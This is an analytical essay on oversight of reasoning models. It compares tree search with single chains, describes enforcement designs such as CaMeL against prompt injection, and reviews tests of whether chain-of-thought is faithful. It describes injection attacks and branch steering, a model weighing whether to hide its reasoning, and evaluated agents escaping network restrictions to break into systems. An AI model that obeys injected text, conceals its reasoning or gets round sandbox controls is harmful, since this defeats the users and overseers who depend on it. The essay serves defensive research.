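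This suggests that transcripts often contain enough information to find the right answer when the vote misses it. The tree could help a person as well as a model, since checking one disputed step takes much less time than reading a whole debate. But the person has to trust the software that builds the tree. It merges steps by comparing numerical representations of their meaning, so it could treat two sentences that differ only in one number as the same step and hide the disagreement.

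The method can't reveal a mistake that every agent makes, because the mistake becomes part of the shared path and the auditor compares only what comes after it. A comparison of first answers can't reveal such a mistake either.

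## The objection that trained reasoning models now search and argue within one chain

Tree search and debate both need a scaffold, but a reasoning model can do something similar in one call. It tries an approach, finds a mistake, then goes back and tries another within a single chain of thought. If its answers are as good as those from tree search, developers have little reason to build the tree, and an overseer loses the separate records of each branch and the code that pruned the branches.

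### How rewarding answers teaches a model to turn back

This training needs problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums or code that comes with tests. The model writes many chains for each problem, the program checks the final answers, and the training makes chains like the successful ones more likely. This reinforces backtracking without anyone having to tell the model to do it, because the model tends to reach the right answer more often when it drops a bad idea in time than when it sticks with it.

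*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) proves a version of this for a toy problem in which reasoning is a walk through a graph. The starting point leads to a fork with W branches, one of which ends at the target. Each branch has K successive stages, with L parallel edges across each stage. A walker at the end of a wrong branch has to go back through every stage to reach the fork. After recrossing a stage, the walker can take one edge towards the fork or any of L edges back towards the dead end. With L = 5, a walker who chooses at random goes the wrong way five times in six.

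Wei and Kim compare two ways to train the walker. The first trains it to imitate the shortest paths to the targets. These paths never contain a dead end, so the walker doesn't learn how to leave one, and its search time grows in proportion to W × Lᴷ. The second uses reinforcement learning. The walker takes its own walks and gets a reward for reaching the target, minus a penalty for length. These walks include dead ends, so it learns to retreat, and its search time grows in proportion to W × K. With three branches, three stages and five edges, W × Lᴷ is 375 and W × K is 9.

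A fresh model can also learn to back out of a bad branch by imitating the second walker, including its detours, so imitation can teach backtracking if the examples contain mistakes. But the walker in this proof has no information about which target it is looking for, so the result explains little about how a model learns to pick a good branch.

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) report something similar in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*. They trained a small language model on Countdown, a puzzle like the Game of 24 but with a varying target number, and rewarded it only for correct answers and the right format. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58% over 250 training steps. At step 40 it was working through combinations mechanically. By step 120 it was writing "Again no luck" and "Maybe we can try using negative numbers", and it checked its results and backtracked more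 often.

Training on Countdown doesn't always produce a visible search. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a model whose chain had shrunk to almost nothing. Asked to make 406 from 261, 278, 194 and 229, it wrote only 261 + 278 − 229 + 194 = 406. The left side equals 504, and 261 + 194 + 229 − 278 would have worked. When the researchers forced such a model to write out its reasoning, the text was incoherent and contradicted the model's answer.

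### Puzzles that once needed a tree

According to the survey *Stop Overthinking* (2025), models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 have internalised this kind of reasoning and rely less on outside methods. In *Inference-Time Computations for LLM Reasoning and Planning*, Parashar, Olson and colleagues (2025) compared such models with Tree of Thoughts on the Game of 24. With a plain prompt, o1 solved 73% of the puzzles and the smaller o1-mini solved 77%. With Tree of Thoughts, the largest Llama 3.1 model solved 69% and GPT-4o solved 62%, at a cost of about $60 per 100 puzzles for GPT-4o.

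The gap was much wider on Blocksworld, where the model has to plan how to restack a set of blocks. o1 solved 99.2% of the problems, while GPT-4o solved 41.5% with a majority vote over five chains and 12.4% with a tree. Parashar and colleagues think the tree did badly because the model often failed to propose correct actions, so exploring more actions didn't help.

The Game of 24 result is weaker evidence than it looks. *MDToC* (2025) reports 88% for GPT-4o with Tree of Thoughts and 9% with a chain of thought, so a good tree around an ordinary model may have beaten o1. Reasoning models also may not have been cheaper, since Parashar and colleagues put their running costs at up to 60 times those of standard models. o1's advantage was that it needed no search code, evaluator prompt or decision about how big a thought should be.

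These were early reasoning models. *OckBench* (2025), a test of accuracy and token use in coding, science and maths, includes results for GPT-5.5, which got 26.0% right with its reasoning turned off and 90.0% at the highest setting. Its average output grew from 260 tokens to 13,271. The gain shows how much a recent model can depend on its chain, though some of it must come from ordinary step-by-step calculation rather than search.

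### One long search or many short attempts

A model can spend the extra computation on one chain that backtracks, or it can write many short, independent attempts and keep one that passes a check. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on Countdown with four numbers and on hard Sudoku grids.

They trained very small models from scratch, which let them control exactly what each one had seen. For each puzzle, one model learned from complete logs of a depth-first search, including dead ends, and the other learned from logs cut down to the correct path. They tested both with the same computing budget. The first model wrote one long search, while the second sampled many short solutions and got credit if any of them was right.

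The short attempts worked better on Countdown, and the long search on Sudoku. Qin and colleagues attribute this partly to the depth of the search. A Countdown puzzle with four numbers takes three operations, so a fresh attempt takes little computation. A hard Sudoku grid has about 60 empty cells, and an attempt that can't backtrack has to fill every one correctly the first time.

On Countdown, the backtracking model also picked up the weaknesses of the algorithm that generated its training logs. That algorithm solved only 57% of the puzzles, and making the model larger didn't help. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score to nearly 70% and made its search less like the algorithm's. It also improved the first attempts of the model trained on direct solutions, which then solved a little over 40%, but that model's attempts became so similar that sampling more of them was less useful.

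In one variation, Qin and colleagues removed an intermediate step from the search logs, so the model had to do that step without writing it down. The backtracking model then did about as well on Countdown as the one that sampled short solutions. Writing out every step had hurt its performance. A developer who trains only for accuracy could therefore end up with chains that record less of the reasoning, even when the model is still searching.

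The models were tiny, with 17 million and 38 million parameters, so the results may not carry over directly to commercial systems. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) offers some support from larger models. It reports that reasoning models told to skip their long chains matched or beat their usual performance as the number of samples grew, and mostly did better at similar token budgets. This again counts a problem as solved if any sample is right. An overseer may not need to read a search if a program can pick out the right answer, but otherwise someone still has to choose between the samples.

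### Several voices in one text

Kim and colleagues make the bolder claim that reasoning models get better answers by simulating a discussion between several perspectives. They call this a "society of thought". If they are right, a single chain might replace multi-agent debate as well as Tree of Thoughts.

They collected chains from DeepSeek-R1 and another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, on 8,262 problems, along with chains from ordinary models built on the same base models. They then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to count four kinds of conversational behaviour: asking and answering questions, shifting perspective, conflict between perspectives, and reconciliation. With length and problem adjusted for, R1's chains were 34.5 percentage points more likely than those of its ordinary counterpart to ask and answer a question, and 21.3 points more likely to shift perspective. For QwQ-32B the differences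 were 45.9 and 37.8 points.

Kim and colleagues also used Gemini to count the voices in each chain and assign each word to a voice. In a chain about rewriting the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", it found seven, including one that produced ideas and one that objected to changes in meaning. To test the method, they gave Gemini transcripts of 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated closely with the true numbers (0.86), and when there were two speakers, it assigned 82% of the words correctly.

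This test shows that Gemini can separate speakers when there are several. All the debates had at least two speakers, so the test doesn't show how often Gemini would find two voices in one person thinking aloud. That is a serious problem because "Wait, that can't be right" counts as a conflict of perspectives under the definitions, and anyone might write it after spotting their own mistake.

The causal experiment used an 8-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs. Kim and colleagues analysed it with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that often match recognisable concepts. They chose a feature that responds to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", mostly in conversation, and strengthened it while the model attempted 1,024 Countdown puzzles. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and all four conversational behaviours became more common.

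That effect is large, but it doesn't establish that the conversation caused the improvement. Strengthening the feature may have changed the tone and improved the reasoning separately. It also made the model check its results almost six more times per chain. Kim and colleagues estimate that checking and similar habits account for only about a fifth of the effect, but their statistical model depends on assumptions about which factors influence which.

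Two other results suggest that conversation in general matters less than the doubling implies. Strengthening a random conversational feature improved accuracy by only about four points more than strengthening a random non-conversational one. Suppressing the surprise feature made all four behaviours rarer but lowered accuracy only from 27.1% to 23.8%.

The training experiments are better evidence. Kim and colleagues first trained small models on correct solutions written as either dialogues or monologues, then used reinforcement learning to train them on Countdown puzzles. After 40 steps, the Qwen model that started with dialogues solved about 38%, and the one that started with monologues solved 28%. That gap nearly closed later in training. With Llama models the gap grew, and after 150 steps the dialogue model solved 40% and the monologue model 18%.

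Dialogue seems to help small models learn, but this may be because it leaves room for objections and second attempts. The paper's sample monologue goes straight to its answer, much like the shortest paths in Wei and Kim's proof. A fairer comparison would use monologues with as many corrections as the dialogues.

There is good evidence that reasoning models write in a more conversational way, and fairly good evidence that some of what comes with this style improves their answers. There is no good evidence that a chain contains separate agents, and Kim and colleagues explicitly decline to take sides on how to interpret the voices. Unlike the first answers in a multi-agent debate, the "voices" in a chain are not independent, because all the earlier text can influence each one. An overseer therefore can't treat agreement between five voices like agreement between five separate samples.

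### Finding the branches in the prose

In a chain, a reader has to infer the branches from phrases such as "wait" or "let's try". Suppose a model working on 4, 9, 10 and 13 begins with 4 + 9 = 13, writes that the remaining numbers are too big, and continues with 10 − 4 = 6. The last step uses the 4 again, so the model must have gone back to the start. In a long proof it can be much harder to tell whether the model has dropped one step or the whole approach, and which earlier results it still relies on.

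A chain may not contain a neat tree to recover. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) finds that chains from early reasoning models resemble search, but does not claim that the models run a tree search. After a failed attempt, a model would try a different approach instead of branching from a particular step. Researchers are building tools to analyze such chains. *ReJump* (2025) represents a chain as a tree with jumps between its nodes, and *ARBOR* (2026) tracks the state of the reasoning to locate the point where a long chain failed. These tools could save a reader a lot of time, but the reader would then depend on the tool's interpretation of the text.

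Nothing enforces a rejection in a chain either. Software that prunes a branch leaves it out of the next prompt, but when a model writes that an idea won't work, the idea stays in its context and can still affect what it writes next. Checks aren't enforced either. *ARBOR*'s prompt for the Game of 24 tells the model to verify that it has used every number once and reached 24, but the model can write "yes" without checking.

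Readers often don't get the chain. Anyone who runs an open-weight model such as R1 can save everything it writes, and can stop it, edit the text and let it continue. But when OpenAI released the closed model o1 in September 2024, it withheld the raw chains and showed users a model-written summary. Google and Anthropic introduced summaries of their models' reasoning in May 2025. These summaries can leave out approaches the model abandoned.

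A model can use part of its reasoning to decide what to reveal. *ReJump* includes a response in which the model repeatedly reconsiders whether its instructions allow it to show its thinking. It writes, "Don't display chain-of-thought text", and considers giving only the final answer.

### The case for a single trace

A tree can be harder to read than a single chain. *Tree-of-Experience* (2026) reports that Tree of Thoughts needed an average of 51.7 model calls per Game of 24 puzzle. To follow that search, a reader has to put dozens of short prompts and replies in order. A chain is already in order, and it often includes a reason for each change of direction.

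The size of this advantage depends on the model. In *OckBench*, GPT-5.4 averaged 3,267 tokens per question on its high setting, which a patient reader could get through. DeepSeek-v4-flash scored similarly but averaged 83,585 tokens on its maximum setting, about the length of a short novel.

The chain is also closer to how the model learned to solve problems, because training rewarded the model for answers it reached by writing text like this, whereas a developer chose the form of an external tree. This is a reason to expect the chain to contain useful information, but it doesn't guarantee that the chain is faithful, which needs separate tests.

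Using a reasoning model in a tree search doesn't necessarily make its reasoning visible. *Means-Ends Analysis Helps LLMs Plan in Continuous-State Domains* (2026) compares several ways of structuring a model's reasoning through prompts, with thinking mode turned off in all seven models so that trained habits wouldn't override the structures being tested. Most developers will leave thinking on because it improves the answers. The model can then do its own search before it writes each node, and the tree will record only what the model chooses to write there.

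## The view that structure gives control only where software enforces it

Nobody can make a reasoning model write down everything it considers, but software can limit what the model's output can trigger. On the enforcement view, a plan in a prompt is therefore only advice. It becomes a constraint when an interpreter, a program that executes code step by step, carries out the plan and does nothing else, because the interpreter then decides the next step instead of the model.

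*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, compares the model to a program running on an operating system. The operating system checks each of the program's requests rather than relying on the program to stay out of other people's files. The paper calls for a *reference monitor* to do the same for agents by comparing every proposed action with an explicit policy before the action takes effect. The monitor would block a forbidden payment whether the model proposed it because of an attack, a mistake or a goal of its own.

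### Two models and an interpreter

Much of the work on enforcement responds to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file, and the agent follows them as if the user had written them. Plan-then-execute helps because the agent makes its plan before it opens the email. But if the executor is a model that reads the email and then picks a tool, the email can still influence its choice.

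*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never receives outside text. A quarantined model reads the outside text but has no tools. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind built on this idea in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), which introduced a system called CaMeL.

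In CaMeL, the privileged model plans by turning the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python, as Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. When the program needs something from an untrusted text, such as an email address, it calls the quarantined model, which returns a value and cannot send instructions back to the privileged model. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a policy before every tool call.

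### Sending Bob the document

The CaMeL paper uses the example of a user who wants to send Bob a document he asked for at their last meeting. The document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes, which the system treats as untrusted because other people may have written in them.

| Step | What the program settles in advance | What depends on untrusted text |
|---|---|---|
| Find the notes | The program opens the latest meeting notes | What the notes contain |
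| Get the document's name | The question for the quarantined model | The name it returns |
| Get Bob's address | The question, and that the answer must be an email address | The address it returns |
| Fetch the document | The program fetches one document | Which document |
| Send it | The program sends one message | Who receives it and what is attached |

If someone has added a line to the notes telling the agent to forward the user's inbox, the program won't forward it, because none of its steps do that. But the quarantined model might return the wrong address, and the program would then carry out all five steps correctly and send the document to a stranger.

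CaMeL closes this gap in the 2023 design with the policy on the last step. The interpreter has recorded that the address came from the notes. It sends the message only if the address is already trusted under the user's rules, and otherwise it can ask the user.

### What the guarantee covers

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) state exactly what a fixed program guarantees, which they call control-flow integrity. The user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions, determine a program, and the agent's tool calls stay within it. Untrusted data cannot add a step or a path.

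Such data can still influence which existing path the agent takes. If a program pays a deposit when a venue is confirmed and writes to the venue when it isn't, the venue's email determines which it does. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *branch steering* for deliberate abuse of this influence.

The value of the guarantee therefore depends on what the program contains. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on banking tasks, including one to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With the policy checks off, the planner twice wrote a program with a branch for every tool. An attack succeeded both times without untrusted text adding a step, because the program already contained the steps the attack needed.

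The banking test combines 16 tasks with nine attacks, giving 144 pairs. In 97 of them, the attack needs a tool call that a sensible program for the user's task wouldn't include, so fixing the program in advance should normally be enough to stop it. In the other 47, the program could contain the call the attacker wants, such as a payment, so protection has to come from the policy or the models.

The policy depends on accurate tracking. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter labels only the values on the branch that runs, so it can miss a dependence when an untrusted condition determines whether a value changes. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) also concludes that labels are insufficient for some plans if they follow data but not control flow.

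Garby and colleagues wrote an alternative interpreter in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs, and proved a stronger property for it. Roughly, untrusted inputs can change the agent's trusted actions only by stopping the program from finishing or through a value the program has explicitly declared it will trust.

CaMeL also treats the user's request as safe. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, object that people can be tricked into giving an assistant a prompt written by an attacker. The planner would then build the attacker's instructions into the program, and the interpreter would carry them out.

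### What enforcement costs

*Trident* (2026) tested CaMeL with policy checks on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with fixed programs but no policies on 112 industrial maintenance tasks from AssetOpsBench. The table shows how many tasks the agents completed when not under attack.

| Tasks | Model | Ordinary agent | CaMeL | Policies |
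|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4.1 | 82.5% | 42.3% | on |
| AgentDojo | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.6% | 46.4% | on |
| AssetOpsBench | GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | off |
| AssetOpsBench | GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | off |
| AssetOpsBench | Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | off |

The policies seem to reduce task completion more than the fixed program does. In the banking tests by Garby and colleagues, CaMeL with GPT-5.2 completed 66.7% of tasks with the policies off and 37.5% with them on. Across the two models tested, attacks succeeded in five of 622 attacked runs with the policies off and in none of 588 with them on. Against the benchmark's fixed list of attacks, losing nearly half the completed tasks to stop fewer than 1% of attacks looks like a bad trade. But the argument for policies is about attackers who study the system and adapt, which the benchmark doesn't test.

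Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, saw a similar drop with their design, whose interpreter cannot add, remove or reorder steps. Turning on its information-flow checks cut success on AgentDojo from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because many legitimate tasks need an action to depend on outside data. Someone who asks an agent to pay an invoice wants it to use the amount on the invoice, but a strict rule against untrusted amounts blocks the payment.

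Exceptions can recover much of the loss. In the agent that Garby and colleagues built, the planner can declare in the program that it will trust a particular value, but only before the agent reads any real outside text. Using GPT-5.2 with enforcement on, this agent completed 75% of the banking tasks. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs, both on a task in which the user had told the agent to make whatever payment a file specified. The exceptions bring back some reliance on the model's judgment, since the planner chooses them.

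Somebody also has to write a policy function for each tool in CaMeL, and Tallam and Miller warn that these rules can become duplicated and inconsistent in a company with hundreds of tools.

### Plans for a screen the planner cannot see

An agent that operates a computer by clicking and typing normally looks at the screen before each action. In a CaMeL design, the planner has no access to the screen, so it has to write a program that covers every situation it can foresee. Foerster and colleagues had the program use one quarantined model to describe the screen and another to check whether the description matched an expectation, such as being on the login page. The program then took the branch written for that result.

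These programs are much larger than those for tasks with well-defined tools. The average AgentDojo program had 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches in about 52 lines of code. The average computer-use program had 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches in about 213 lines. Roughly half of its nodes were fallbacks that didn't run in any given attempt.

Foerster and colleagues tested the design on 109 computer tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed as an ordinary agent. With the isolated planner, the model completed 28.4% of them on the first attempt and 56.9% at least once in five attempts. The paper's headline claim of retaining up to 57% of performance uses the five-attempt figure. To benefit from five attempts, a user needs a way to recognise a successful one, and on a real computer, failed attempts may already have changed files or sent messages. The design used 1.88 times as many tokens as the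 ordinary agent.

Policies are also harder to write for this kind of agent. A call to a payment tool always means a payment, but a click at a given point on the screen could log in, delete a file or open an advertisement. Foerster and colleagues therefore tested the fixed program without policies.

They point out that a person can inspect and approve such a program before it runs. But that person has to check 213 lines instead of the few steps of a flight booking, and can't know in advance which half will matter. So here a feature that increases control also makes the plan harder to read.

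### Several agents and whole-plan checks

Protecting each agent separately doesn't protect the group. Suppose a lead agent reads a web page and includes part of it in a message to another agent. The second agent treats the message as its user's request, so its planner reads untrusted text as a trusted instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about what the agents can do, any group with at least one untrusted source has this problem.

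Multi-CaMeL splits every message into an instruction and a set of data. Its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving planner never sees the data.

They tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. Across five models, attacks succeeded in an average of 12.9% of runs without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Compared with no CaMeL, multi-CaMeL lowered success on ordinary tasks from 78.4% to 24.7% for GPT-4.1, from 86.6% to 66.0% for GPT-5.5, and from 91.1% to 84.4% for Claude Fable 5, not counting tasks Claude Fable 5 refused to do.

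Stronger planners thus tend to lose less, but they may also need less protection. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this test without any enforcement, so it lost about 20 points under multi-CaMeL with no gain in security. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that a large competition found successful attacks against every leading model it included. A model that resists all known attacks may still fail against new ones, but multi-CaMeL guarantees control-flow integrity as long as its interpreter works as intended.

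A different extension deals with rules about a whole plan, which CaMeL can't easily express because it checks one tool call at a time. For example, a company may require its security agent to resolve or escalate every incident ticket before finishing. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, check such rules before any tool runs. They convert the planner's program into a map of all the states it could pass through and state the rules in temporal logic, a notation for claims about what happens over time. In this notation, AG φ means that φ holds in every state on every path, and AF φ means that every path eventually reaches a state where φ holds. One rule is

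AG(send message → recipient trusted)

A program that takes Bob's address from untrusted messages and then writes to him breaks this rule. The checker returns the path that breaks it, which the planner can use to repair the program. No tool has run yet, so the feedback contains no text from outside. Girrens and Wang don't allow even this feedback, because a planner that keeps revising an unsafe plan might eventually find a version that passes the checks.

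The checker covers every branch, including those a tired reader would skip. It also allows for a loop running any number of times, so it can reject some safe plans.

### When the content decides the plan

These designs deliberately give up some generality. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper whose patterns constrain agents to "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks". The loss is greatest for requests like "take care of what the caterer's email asks for", because the planner can't write the steps without reading the email.

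*Trident* introduced 45 tasks to test this, 43 of which leave part of the plan to outside content. Without an attack, CaMeL completed 7.4% of them with GPT-4.1 and 8.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An ordinary agent with GPT-4.1 completed about 86%, but attacks in the content succeeded against it 68.1% of the time. None succeeded against CaMeL. In 574 of CaMeL's 1,215 runs with GPT-4.1, the policy blocked a harmless call because it depended on untrusted data.

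The *Trident* system lets the planner revise its plan after the agent reads the email, but the planner learns about the email only through questions with a fixed set of answers. A monitor charges log₂ k bits for a question with k possible answers. Whether the email contains an invoice costs 1 bit, and which of three known suppliers sent it costs log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Messages about whether an action succeeded can cost bits too. If the budgets are β bits for answers and σ bits for these messages, untrusted text can produce at most

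2^(β + σ)

different sequences of visible actions, with the user's input and the models' random choices held constant.

This bound is exact but loose. The median run used at least 24 bits in total, enough for almost 17 million sequences, and any of them could be harmful if the policy permits it. The budgets never ran out in the main tests, so the protection came from the policies, the user's approval and hiding the text.

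Under attack, the system completed between 54% and 74% of the tasks, depending on the model, and asked for approval about once per run. No attack succeeded if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action, but up to 4.8% succeeded if the user approved everything. So when the plan depends on content, some of the control depends on a person reading the requests properly.

### Control without an explanation

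An enforced program is a better guide to what an agent can do than a plan in a prompt, because the interpreter can't deviate from it. The interpreter also records where each value came from, so if the document went to the wrong address, an overseer can trace the address back to the meeting notes. This tracing is closer to evidence grounding than to faithfulness, since an overseer can't tell from the records why the quarantined model picked that address or why the planner wrote those steps.

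Suppose the planner adds a step that copies Bob's document to a shared folder, and the policy permits it. The interpreter will run the step whether it results from a misread request, is meant as a backup or serves some other purpose. CaMeL protects the planner's program from untrusted text, but it relies on the policy to protect the user from the planner. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accordingly leaves deceptive behaviour within models outside its scope.

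The paper also acknowledges that enforcing a policy doesn't show that the policy captures what people want. A rule such as "do not share sensitive data" has no exact meaning until someone decides what counts as sensitive. If a language model translates the rule into code, it may make a mistake that the interpreter then enforces exactly.

A more basic objection is that a capable agent will find a way around the software. In 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation used a shared service for software packages to get past network restrictions, and then broke into systems at Hugging Face and OpenAI. The paper replies that enforcement was incomplete because the restrictions covered direct connections but not the indirect route through the shared service. That is a fair description, but it makes the enforcement view hard to refute, since any escape can be taken as proof of a gap in enforcement. An overseer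 can rely on enforcement only as far as someone has checked every route by which the agent can act.

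## Does the answer depend on the reasoning that is shown?

Software can limit what an agent does, but an overseer who wants to know why the agent did something usually has only the text that the model wrote. If the answer doesn't depend on that text, the text may mislead the overseer, and editing it won't change the answer. Researchers test for this dependence by altering the text, or the question that leads to it, and checking whether the answer changes.

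### Cutting, corrupting and biasing a chain

Suppose someone asks a model whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. The model writes that The Shins formed in 1996 and Paramore in 2004, and answers yes.

A *truncation test* cuts the chain short, perhaps after the first date, and makes the model answer immediately. If the model still answers yes, it didn't need the rest of the text. The omitted step may still describe the computation correctly, because a model that has learned both dates can compare them internally and then write out the same comparison.

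In a *corruption test*, researchers plant a mistake in the model's reasoning, such as 2006 for The Shins, and let the model continue from there. If the answer changes to no, the model was using the date. If the answer stays yes, the model may have ignored the date, or it may have noticed the mistake and worked around it, which is good reasoning. Researchers tend to run this test only on chains that led to a correct answer, as *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) does, so the results reveal little about wrong answers, which an overseer most needs to understand.

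A *bias test* changes the question instead of the reasoning, for example by adding that the user thinks the answer is no. If the model switches to no and its chain never mentions the user's opinion, the chain has left out something that affected the answer. This is more direct evidence of unfaithfulness than an answer that stays the same after part of the chain is cut or a mistake is added. But the test covers only the influence that the researcher added, and it provides no evidence about the chain when that influence doesn't change the answer.

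A chain can also fail the bias test and still affect the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) tested chains that hadn't mentioned a planted hint by making the model unlearn the content of a step and checking whether its answer changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains that could be scored contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned. A Gemma model did worse on this test but better on another, so a single test of a model can mislead.

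Task difficulty matters too. In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) had a small model judge whether requests for music playlists were harmful or hateful. They planted a flawed step halfway through its reasoning and tracked an internal signal associated with safety. The flawed step disturbed this signal for many steps in hard cases but only briefly in easy ones. They had defined hard cases as those in which planted errors made the model's judgments much worse, so the definition itself accounts for some of this difference. Still, the result fits the argument by Korbak and colleagues that a model has to rely on its written reasoning only when a problem is too hard to solve without it.

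### Answering subquestions in separate contexts

The founding experiment on whether structure changes these results came from Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. They compared an ordinary chain of thought with *factored decomposition*, which works as follows:

1. The model reads the question and writes a list of subquestions. Some can refer to the answers to others.
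2. The software sends each subquestion that is ready to a fresh copy of the model, which doesn't see the original question.
3. The model reads the answers and updates the list. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until it signals that it has enough information.
4. The model answers the original question using the collected subquestions and answers.

For the two bands, one copy of the model would be asked when The Shins formed and another when Paramore formed, and neither would be shown the question those dates were needed to answer.

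A third method also used subquestions, but the model wrote and answered them all in one continuous text. With this method, researchers can distinguish the effect of using subquestions from the effect of answering them in separate contexts.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested one model, a fine-tuned version of the base model behind Claude 1.3. They used 1,200 questions, 300 from each of four sets. Two sets required combining several facts, one covered elementary science, and one asked about common misconceptions.

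| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to truncation (score) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy change when the user suggests a wrong answer | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |
| Accuracy change when every example has the answer A | −1.2 points | −2.8 points | +2.1 points |
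| Average of the two bias tests | −11.3 points | −16.0 points | −3.6 points |

The truncation score is higher when the model needs more of its reasoning to reach its final answer. Only separate contexts changed it much. For planted mistakes, the question format alone accounts for most of the increase.

The bias results are the most useful for an overseer. Writing subquestions in one context made the model more likely to follow the user's suggestion, while answering them in separate contexts made it much less likely to. So it was probably the separation that reduced the bias, not the subquestion format. A copy of the model that hasn't seen the user's opinion can't change an answer, such as a date, to fit it. The software guarantees this by controlling what each copy reads, much as CaMeL keeps untrusted text away from its planner. This guarantee supports the enforcement view.

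The protection is incomplete because the model sees the suggestion both when it writes the subquestions and when it gives the final answer. This may explain why accuracy still fell by 9.2 points. The average change of −3.6 points makes the method look slightly better than it is, because it includes a 2.1-point gain that Radhakrishnan and colleagues attribute to noise.

Factored decomposition's greater sensitivity to mistakes is harder to interpret. It suggests that the answer depends more on the written reasoning, so an overseer who corrects a step is more likely to correct the answer. But factored decomposition was also less accurate, and a model may change its answer more easily when it was already unsure. The method also gives the model short answers from separate contexts, which leaves it less material that could reveal a mistake. Even then, about two-thirds of the answers stayed the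 same when the reasoning contained a mistake.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues point out that they had no access to the model's true reasoning and tested only one model. No one seems to have published a replication on models from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether separate contexts would help a reasoning model as much, or would still lower its accuracy by four points.

### Editing a checklist

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, ran a related test on newer models. In each task, a fixed rule turns a written structure into an answer. In one, the model grades a chemistry answer by marking the items of a rubric true or false and adding up the points. The researchers changed some of the marks and asked for the grade again. A model that used the rubric would give the grade that followed from the new marks.

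Their main measure counts a case as faithful only if the model's answers match both its own structure and the edited one. On three of the four tasks, the twelve models scored on average about 18–23 points lower on this measure than on matching their own structure alone. Part of that gap is built in, because a model that often adds up marks wrongly has two chances to fail. It is fairer to compare how often the answers matched before and after the edit, averaged over the models:

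| Task | Structure | Matches the model's own structure | Matches the edited structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | Rubric | 63% | 58% |
| Checking facts | Answers to subquestions | 70% | 55% |
| Predicting what code returns | Record of each variable | 46% | 30% |
| Checking a statement against a table | Query | 29% | 48% |

In this comparison, the models followed edited rubrics nearly as well as their own, and edited table queries better than their own. They followed edited code records much less well. The largest model's answers matched its own code records in 74% of cases and the edited ones in 17%. It could probably work out the result directly from the code, so it didn't need the record.

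The models were generally more likely to follow edits that introduced errors than edits that corrected them, even though ignoring a planted error is often sensible. This is a problem for the readability view, since people mostly edit a model's reasoning to correct it.

Somov and colleagues report that firmer instructions helped only a little, but the problem largely disappeared when an outside tool computed the answer from the structure. The tool needs a fixed rule, which exists for adding up a rubric but not for judging whether a holiday plan is good. The researchers also turned off the Qwen models' built-in reasoning, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length before they answer.

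### Whether models admit to using a hint

Training on a structured format can make a model acknowledge hints more often. In *ReFIne*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained small models to write down their understanding of a problem, the facts they would rely on and a plan before they started reasoning. The researchers then added a line claiming that an authoritative professor had indicated the correct answer. They counted how often a model acknowledged this hint on problems it solved only with the hint.

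On grade-school maths, the structured 4-billion-parameter model acknowledged the hint in 98% of these cases, compared with 72% for a matched model trained to reason without the structure. The difference was much smaller in some tests, such as hard science questions, where the 8-billion-parameter models acknowledged the hint in 86% of cases with the structure and 82% without it. Sun and colleagues think the list of facts helps because the model has to write down everything it will use, including the hint.

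The structured models also gained about 1.35 times as much accuracy from the hints, so they disclosed the influence more but were not less affected by it. Factored decomposition instead keeps the influence out of part of the reasoning. An overseer would prefer the list of facts for learning about a suggestion and separate contexts for helping the model resist it.

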